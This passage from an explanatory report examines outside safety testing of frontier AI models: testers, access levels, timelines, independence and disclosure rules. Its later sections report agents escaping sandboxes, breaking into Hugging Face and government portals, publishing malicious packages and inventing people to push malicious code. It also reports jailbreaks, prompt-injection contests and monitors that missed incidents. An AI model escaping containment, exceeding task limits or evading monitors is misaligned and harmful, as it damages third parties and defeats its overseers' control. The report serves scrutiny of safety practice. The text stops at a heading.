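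AISI tests both what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. In its evaluation of GPT-5.5, expert red teamers found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including in long conversations where the model acted as an agent. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports that neither GPT-5.5 nor any earlier model had completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system. The jailbreak is strong evidence because one working example proves that a safeguard can fail. The unfinished attack proves less, although AISI's simulations were easier than a real attack in that they had no active defenders.

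Governments and companies are also trying to make tests easier to repeat. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announced agreements with both institutes in May. The work with CAISI includes shared datasets and procedures for adversarial testing. The Frontier Model Forum says results from different assessors are currently hard to compare because the field has no technical standards for these tests.

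### Who tested GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, has sections on tests by Gray Swan, AISI and Apollo Research, a group that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. Futurum Group's industry analysis, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, summarises the AISI and Apollo results. SecureBio published its own assessment, as did the security company Irregular in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

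| Tester | What it tested | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Resistance to hidden instructions | 1,810 selected attacks | About a third as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to give way within 15 attempts |
| AISI | Whether the model stays within its task | Simulated tasks, including some with explicit limits | Went beyond the limits in a minority of cases, including simulated attacks on the software supply chain |
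| Apollo Research | Deceptive behaviour | Tests of whether the model falsifies data | Falsified data much less often than Sol, but did not improve on every measure |
| Irregular | Ability to attack computer systems | Three sets of hacking challenges | Solved 86 of 226 challenges in the main set, compared with 34 for Sol |
| SecureBio | Willingness to help evade the screening of DNA orders | Requests to a version with the biological filters off | Refused without help from the filters |

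Whether a better score means a safer model depends on what the test measures. Gray Swan and SecureBio tested resistance to misuse, so fewer successful attacks and more refusals are good news. Irregular tested ability, and Astra solved 38% of the challenges in the main set, up from 15% for Sol, which means Astra could do more damage if the safeguards failed. Astra had no success against fully hardened targets, but OpenAI still classed it as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown weaknesses in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

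OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised tasks. AISI's tests are consistent with that, but they also found some overreach even when the instructions stated the limits clearly, which OpenAI's overall figures could hide. A buyer who plans to let the model change software unsupervised needs to know both findings.

### Sponsoring open contests

A contest lets a company test its model against people it would not have thought to recruit. The top performer in Gray Swan's first online Arena, which opened in September 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that contestants in the first competition broke models from every company. They often broke open models from Chinese developers within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants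 could usually break them within about a day.

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with its largest competition so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the $300,000 in prizes, and new scenarios were released each week until 2 November. The competition focused on indirect prompt injection, which means attacking an agent with hidden instructions. For example, a contestant might hide text on a web page to try to make a visiting agent obey it instead of the user. An attack works only if the agent's actions break its rules, so getting it to say something rude is not enough.

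The agents work in simulated environments, so a successful attack doesn't take money from a real bank account. Before the contest, Gray Swan and outside testers attack the environments to see whether an agent could escape. During the contest, a human participant has to direct each agent, and Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores an agent doing things it shouldn't.

The public Arena uses only models with their safeguards on. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI developers, sometimes with unprotected models. Only vetted participants who sign confidentiality agreements can join these. Private contests lose some of the variety of public ones, but they keep dangerous models away from people who haven't been vetted.

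Prizes also influence what people test, because contestants have good reason to focus on attacks that can win money. The sponsors' contest was about hidden instructions, so a model that did well in it could still be easy to persuade to help with a biological weapon. Jailbreak bounties, which pay people outside a fixed competition, could have a similar effect.

### Testers find what they know how to look for

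Readers of a system card need to know who the outside testers were, what they tried and which version of the model they had. Ahmad and colleagues list these among the details a developer may choose to publish. These details matter because a team of chemists who work in English may accurately report that they found nothing wrong with a model that spreads election rumours in Swahili. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time, so even a well-chosen expert may miss things.

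Suitable testers are getting harder to find. As models learn more advanced science, fewer people can tell whether an answer is dangerous or merely sounds impressive. Attacking agents also takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to do this work has shrunk. The Arena's online community has stayed at about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking without the company's efforts to keep people involved.

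Gray Swan trains newcomers through its new Arena, which has permanent challenges for beginners, certificates, and a route to paid or practical work on real tests for the best performers. Fredrikson believes that an undergraduate from a non-technical subject could become fairly competent without years of experience. That may be enough to find many jailbreaks, but judging whether a new laboratory method would work still takes a specialist. OpenAI uses automated attackers for more of the routine work so that experts can concentrate on the hardest questions.

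### Confidential findings are hard to check

Outside testers see unreleased products, so OpenAI has them sign confidentiality agreements. It also reviews and approves what they publish, to protect secrets and check the facts. Its contracts treat the outputs of unreleased versions, and testers' own work based on them, as confidential. These terms cover some of the most informative tests, because those tests use versions without filters or refusals, which normally never reach the public.

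OpenAI does allow testers to publish some of this work. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports on its models after such a review, and SecureBio described results from unreleased versions of GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after the launch. But an outsider would need nearly the same version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules to repeat those tests. Without them, reviewers can examine only the documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for example, assessed how transparent and verifiable the card was but did not test the models.

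Some secrecy is justified because a report that included a working jailbreak would help attackers until the developer fixed the problem. Ahmad and colleagues recommend strict control over who sees such findings. But a company can withhold the prompts and still publish how many people tested the model, how long they spent and how often they succeeded.

### The work can harm the testers

People who test safeguards against abuse or violence have to think like an abuser and read what the model produces. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this can cause psychological harm, especially to members of the groups that the material attacks. A company can't solve this simply by leaving those people out, because they may also be the best at recognising such material. The paper recommends mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Anthropic hires crowd workers through outside platforms for some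 of its adversarial testing, and its contracts with those platforms include standards for the workers' wellbeing.

Testers who find dangerous information have to keep it secret. If a biologist gets a model to explain a missing step in making a weapon, the biologist and everyone who grades the transcript now know that step. Developers limit the risk of leaks by controlling access to the models and the findings. Early access can also give testers an advantage over rivals in their own research or business, which Ahmad and colleagues regard as a fairness problem that developers still need to address.

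## Access, time and independence of outside testers

The developer decides which version of a model outsiders may test, how long they have and how much they may publish. These conditions sometimes rule out a useful result. Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* notes that Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before launch, and another two days later. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken significant time to develop. Anthropic could truthfully say that Apollo had received the model early, but customers learned almost nothing about the model's safety from that.

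### What each kind of access can reveal

A tester who has access only to the finished product can't tell from a refusal whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or a filter is hiding it. Limits on the number of requests can also leave testers with too few attempts for a reliable estimate.

Outside testers who want to measure that ability need the same unfiltered or helpful-only versions that internal red teams use. Charnock and colleagues, who sort access into levels, count both as black-box access because the tester still sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

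Black-box access can include the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If a model fails a hacking task, its reasoning may help a tester tell whether it lacked the skill, refused or deliberately underperformed. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour.

Grey-box access adds some data from inside the model. A language model produces text one fragment at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next fragment. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who can only send requests would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who can read the probabilities can multiply them along that answer to calculate how likely it is, but only for answers the tester has thought of. Grey-box testers may also retrain the model on their own data to bring out abilities that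 ordinary questions miss. Retraining tests matter most when customers can retrain the model too, for instance because the developer publishes its weights.

White-box access lets a tester read and change a model's activations, which are the numbers passing through the network as it works. It also gives the tester gradients, which measure how a small change would affect the output. An attack program can use gradients to search for a jailbreak systematically instead of guessing. Testers can also look for internal signs of lying when an answer seems honest. On models with published weights, these methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that questioning missed. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a model with private weights.

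Company documents help testers decide where to look and how to interpret what they find. A summary of the training data indicates which dangerous subjects the model may have learned. The developer's standing instructions to the model can explain why it seems not to know something when it is actually refusing to answer. Full records of the company's own tests let outsiders check its claims, which makes them stronger evidence than an assurance alone. OpenAI once gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

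One kind of access doesn't necessarily make up for the lack of another. For example, a model may have a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase can set off. A tester who doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to find the backdoor by asking questions, even with a full description of the training data.

### Three levels of access

Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each including everything in the one before.

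| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Requests to several versions, including some without refusals or filters; the model's reasoning | Outline of the training data, the model's instructions and tools, and details of its safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Retraining on the tester's own data; output probabilities; the filters' responses | Technical settings and a detailed account of how the company ran its own tests | Large jumps in ability |
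| AL3 | Activations and gradients; full access to the filters | Full internal test reports, a breakdown of the training data and the rules for employees' access | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the test result |

Testers would get at least 20 business days at the first two access levels (AL1 and AL2) and more at the third. Charnock and colleagues regard AL1 as the minimum under the EU code and AL2 as clearly achievable for leading companies, but acknowledge that others could read the code differently. They relied on public information, so some testers may have better access than they assume.

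A company might give an evaluator access to a model's activations but only three days to study them. A reader therefore needs to know how much time the evaluator had and which documents the company provided, as well as the type of model access.

Deeper access also creates risks for the developer. Someone who can see a model's output probabilities may be able to work out parts of its design, and a dishonest evaluator could use a version without refusals to plan a cyberattack. An organisation that works for several developers might also accidentally carry one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, having evaluators work on site, giving them temporary accounts and recording what they do. These measures take staff time, which is scarce shortly before a launch.

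### How long testers get

Under the EU code, a testing period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Nearly all the periods Chen found were shorter. The table gives a selection.

| Model | Launch | Tester | Published period |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
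| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI; three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR received its first version of GPT-5 four weeks before release, but its evaluation took three weeks. An evaluator who gets a model seven days before launch may have less than seven days to test it, because the company needs time to act on the results.

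Some earlier access periods were longer. OpenAI's red teamers had access to a series of unfinished versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024. Most rows in the table describe a single organisation's evaluation instead, so the difference doesn't prove that testing has become more rushed.

Chen compiled the list with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, checked some of the entries and advises readers to consult the originals. The list omits every test whose length the developer and tester kept private, so it may not represent the industry. The tested version may also differ from the one customers get. Longer testing makes that more likely, because developers keep changing a model until shortly before launch. For example, SecureBio worked on GPT-6.2 Astra over 15 weekdays but had the updated versions for only about the last week.

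In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which publishes an index of AI companies' safety practices, compared outside testing at eight developers. It reported the longest continuous access that any one evaluator received before release:

- OpenAI gave more than two weeks and up to three for GPT-5.
- Google DeepMind gave more than three weeks and up to five for Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- xAI gave more than five weeks for Grok 4.

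The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The developers may have skipped it or may not have disclosed it.

xAI's answer conflicts with a later statement by Charnock and colleagues that no leading company appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days. But xAI did not name its testers, so outsiders can't check its answer with them. The figures are also maximums, and a company's other testers may have had much less time.

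The timing of outside tests matters as well as their length. According to the institute, outside testers finished work on GPT-5 only after OpenAI had deployed it broadly inside the company. xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai reported that their outside tests ended before broad internal deployment. If staff are already using a model widely, testing it before customers get it comes too late to protect the company's own systems.

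### Who pays and who chooses the testers

Developers usually choose their own outside testers, and some pay them. Google DeepMind paid the evaluators of Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not name them. The evaluators chose their own methods, then gave Google their data and analyses. Google's experts rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports, so the published conclusions were the company's.

Some testers have other ties to the developer. More than 70 experts took part in the Microsoft AI Red Team's tests of GPT-5, and Chen points out that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor. Z.ai used a research academy that belongs to China's industry ministry, so its testers were somewhat independent of the company but not of the government.

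*OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to have evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture work inside the company, and will pay Accenture at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic wrote that a shared fund or the government should pay for such evaluations, but that neither source of funding exists yet. Constantin contrasts this arrangement with Europe's system of product assessment, in which assessors have no commercial stake in what they assess.

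Paid testers can do honest work, and most need income from somewhere, but a firm that hopes to renew a contract has a reason to avoid upsetting the developer that pays it. Refusing payment removes that incentive without making the tester fully independent, because the developer still controls access to the next model.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, says the research nonprofit is taking no fee for six weeks of work at OpenAI. OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and workspace. It must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and it can reject people over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Those grounds are reasonable, but a company could also use them to keep out a critic.

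### What testers may publish

As of late 2025, outside evaluators of Anthropic's models could publish their findings after the company reviewed them and possibly removed some material. OpenAI's right of approval did not cover tests that evaluators ran independently on a released model, but the company decided which parts of their work appeared in its system cards. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that its evaluators could publish without approval once a model was released.

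A developer that keeps the evaluators' questions could train its next model to answer them, which would inflate later results. Signatories of the EU code therefore promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' permission. Google and xAI said they did not keep them, Anthropic used settings that prevented storage, and OpenAI offered the same on request where it was technically possible.

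On 28 September 2026, as Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outsiders, NPR reported widespread questions about whether AI safety testing was scientifically mature or independent enough (Huo, 2026, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*). The companies' restrictions on outside testers protect trade secrets and keep attackers from learning about unfixed weaknesses. OpenAI also argues that outside assessments protect it against "self-confirmation", so it has an interest in hearing about problems, though not necessarily in publishing them.

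OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessments increasingly need to disclose, including the system tested, the tools it had, the methods used to bring out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. The list comes from *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which OpenAI published in May 2026. Even when an assessment discloses all of this, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company removed a passage to protect a secret or to avoid embarrassment.

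### OpenAI's plan to admit testers during training

On 12 September 2026, after OpenAI's models had escaped a test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they found. Ten days later, OpenAI announced that outside groups would be able to assess its models during training, not only before launch. It said it was in talks with METR, Redwood Research and others, but did not announce a partner, a date or terms of access.

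Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also published four areas for outsiders to assess and seven principles for the work. One area is the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is managing the risks of an activity adequately. Each must state its assumptions and any remaining risk. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports the argument, whether staff followed the stated conditions and whether training rewards deception. Another area is the safeguards, which assessors would test with grey-box access. OpenAI also wants them to study how AI agents interact with access controls and other protections under realistic conditions.

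The principles include giving developers time to fix problems before publication, which is ordinary practice in software security. They also let developers request redactions, which leaves more room for disagreement unless the company and the assessor agree beforehand what counts as confidential.

The plan also depends on safety cases, which OpenAI is still learning to write. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls them an "aspirational north star" and says the company is still working on a framework for them. Assessors can point out gaps in a draft, but they will find it harder to judge whether a safety case is good enough until OpenAI has decided what a good one must contain.

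OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will study | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers' controls, and whether the safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, mainly to monitor and correct training | Results go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; some become public |
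| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; public report |

This is deeper access than most earlier testers had. METR can sample versions saved during training and read the records of OpenAI's monitoring systems. Goodfire works on model internals, which is close to the white-box access that Charnock and colleagues thought nobody had tried on a private model. But Goodfire's role is also the least independent of the four, since it mainly helps OpenAI's staff improve their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this role to contract work, but also cites a report that Goodfire had turned down a possible takeover by OpenAI worth more than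 $5 billion, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

Apollo's terms address unexplained redactions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how a redaction affected its conclusions. It can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

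Transluce has similar rights, and it will report which requests for further access OpenAI approved or refused. But it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. Its complete findings, including those about internal models, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can press for changes.

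In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics compare these terms with Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx thinks those conversations matter because employees can point out what an assessor has missed. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly abandon.

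OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. For now, OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for more access. Transluce agrees with the critics that its access is not comparable to an employee's, but it regards the pilot as a first step and plans a broader assessment with OpenAI in early 2027.

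### The dispute over British access

A government can also restrict who tests a model. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI until US officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a senior US official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official also defended the request by saying that the companies were American and that the policy applied to every new frontier model.

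The stated reason has some merit, because a model that can find unknown weaknesses in software is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed them, and each additional organisation with early access could leak it. But delaying AISI's work could leave weaknesses like the GPT-5.5 jailbreak in place at launch.

Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that only a group of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners quickly. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access. Because the testing is voluntary, British officials had little power to object.

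The request would have delayed British testing without banning it, but a delay can still prevent testing before release if the US review lasts until launch. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on 22 September, two days before Politico's report. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) identifies them as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If the request covered those models, AISI had already lost its chance to test them before release.

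On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its short-lived restriction and that American developers could again give AISI early access to their models. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes this as a softer stance on international safety work. The change does not require companies to share their models with AISI.

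## Security accidents during testing

Testing how well a model can hack puts other people's computers at risk. To see what the model can do, the developer turns off the filters that block attacks and provides working tools, such as a command line. The developer also sets a task that rewards persistence and runs the test thousands of times. The main protection for outsiders is the sandbox, the closed computing environment the model works in. In April 2026 Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape from a sandbox, and the model did so and posted details online, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). Nobody had told the models to escape in the accidents that became known from July onwards.

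### OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software through a service on OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used a previously unknown weakness in that service to reach the internet on 8 July.

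The agents then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, because they had inferred it might hold the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they downloaded four private code repositories and reached credentials and some internal data. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that they also broke into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence of tampering with its public models. According to a letter to OpenAI from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress, roughly 1,200 agents coordinated with each other, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

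Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, then disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI discovered its role in the intrusion on 20 July, after an alert about agents attacking its internal systems led investigators to stolen Hugging Face credentials.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop. In late May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of the software service. Staff rebuilt the service, closed the weaknesses they had found and let hacking tests resume on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within about a day. In a multistate letter of 4 August,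 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated.

OpenAI ended the ExploitGym tests, shut down the research model and began adding independent layers of network control. It also expanded the automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions during training and testing. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the stricter controls would slow its research. Staff who receive a severe alert are now expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June. OpenAI also says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, although it is easier to detect an incident that has already been studied.

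### Anthropic's tests reach real companies

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. All six involved environments run by Irregular, which also tests OpenAI's models.

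The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they must break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's prompt told them they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular that neither had noticed.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
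- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The earliest of these cases dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything. Rep. Casar's office wrote in a second letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The rarity of the incidents supports that criticism. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, and Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact. A random 1% sample would have had only about a 6% chance of including at least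 one of the six.

On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, which its full review had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried it out in January. Before the disclosure, the company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had said they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 case from various points with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with roughly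 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was simulated, so the 30% may not apply to real targets. Anthropic has given METR access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

### The accidents at Irregular and AISI

On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents at two outside testers. One happened in the same Irregular environment, where an OpenAI model that was supposed to have no internet access broke into a real website whose address matched the name of its fictional target. It also found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, after which it paused the tests and added safeguards.

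The other tester was Britain's AISI, which had left the internet connection open so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. Keeping agents within the test therefore depended on their instructions. The prompt identified the simulated networks they were allowed to attack but contained no explicit limits on what they could do on the internet.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. The runs weren't independent, because some agents reused accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left online. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often either model would take such actions elsewhere.

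In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented people to press for its approval. A human volunteer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm but said that several attempts had come close to succeeding.

The activity began on 25 July. Three days later, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff ended the tests within an hour. They briefed the National Cyber Security Centre that day, according to Pinsent Masons. AISI now requires a specific reason for giving a test internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run. It is also adding checks that each task has a legitimate solution, because faulty prompts had sometimes led agents to conclude that none existed.

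### Government websites and a German wiki

More cases emerged in September, some of them found by outsiders. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki that OpenAI's agents had turned into a message board in May. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Reuters reporters Satter and Seetharaman then found that agents had used more than ten other websites in this way, and described this activity as closer to spam than hacking.

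The Australian case was more serious. On 18 June an OpenAI agent working on a health research task reached non-public data on a portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). The task wasn't a hacking test, so precautions only for hacking tests would not have covered it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) says the agent reached four government systems in all. OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August while reviewing old training and test records, but did not tell the government until 10 September, in an email to a public inbox. It later said it had wanted to finish investigating first and should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

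On 25 September OpenAI said its agents had also used US Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data. The company reported access only to public information there, so its findings don't support the word "infiltrated" in the title of Moon (2026), *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites*. But Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a simple hack on an Education Department website. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the attempt failed and that the department found no effect on its systems. Transluce also found misuse of other federal and state websites, though it couldn't clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. OpenAI is continuing its review and notifying organisations whose systems its agents may have affected.

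### Setting up a dangerous test safely

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow the practices in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026). By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model, and the tester must verify this before each evaluation. The tester should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. One barrier is not enough, because a capable model may find a weakness that its developer doesn't know about, as happened at OpenAI.

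The targets should be dummies with names that no real organisation uses. Testers can use domain names reserved for testing, such as those ending in ".test". The task should also be solvable, since an agent with no legitimate solution is more likely to look for a solution elsewhere. Anthropic wants prompts to include "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a model is told it has no internet access but does, it has a reason to treat real computers as part of the exercise.

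During the run, a monitor should compare the model's actions and network traffic with the rules of the exercise. If the model breaks the rules, the monitor should end the run and alert a person. Reading the model's reasoning is not enough. When Anthropic tried its new after-the-fact monitors on the first three incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

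The cases with usable dates show how much sooner monitoring during a test can find a problem than a review of old records.

| Incident | How the tester found it | Time to discovery | Time from discovery to notifying those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Alert during testing, then contact with the victim | 9 days from the start of the break-in | Same day |
| Anthropic's first three cases | Later review | About three months for the earliest | 3 days, for those it could reach |
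| AISI | Security monitoring | 3 days | Up to a week |
| Australian government | Later review | About two months | About four weeks |

Organisations harmed by a testing accident need to hear about it early so that they can change passwords and look for damage before the developer finishes its investigation. The developer and tester should therefore agree beforehand who will check the network, who will watch the run, who can stop it and who will notify victims. Anthropic and Irregular both assumed that the connection was closed, and neither had checked it. OpenAI has promised to review how it divides these tasks with its testers.

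These precautions can make a test less realistic. Testing an agent without internet access can't reveal everything a human attacker could do with that agent. Anthropic will consider tests with internet access case by case, depending on whether it can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds the test's limits.

### The European Commission's inquiries

OpenAI sent an incident report about the German wiki to the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Commission also asked both companies for documents about the Hugging Face and Anthropic break-ins because it judged the information they had volunteered insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests cover outside evaluation, monitoring of how models are used, and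 security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape.

Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The European Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Regulators may not have the power to act under the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption puts both sets of break-ins beyond the law. A US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, contains a similar exception. It would require companies to report serious events only when they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

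Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption also fits OpenAI's research model, which was never meant for sale, better than it fits GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the Hugging Face intrusion but was already available to customers. The Commission could argue that OpenAI had to consider Sol's behavior in testing when assessing the risks of the version on sale, even though that version had safeguards the tested one lacked.

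## How test findings change or stop a release

Most tests end with a report rather than a break-in, and the developer then has to decide whether a finding calls for a repair, a narrower release or no release. OpenAI's preparations for GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026 show these steps unusually well because the company published parts of its reasoning before the launch.

### From a finding to a decision

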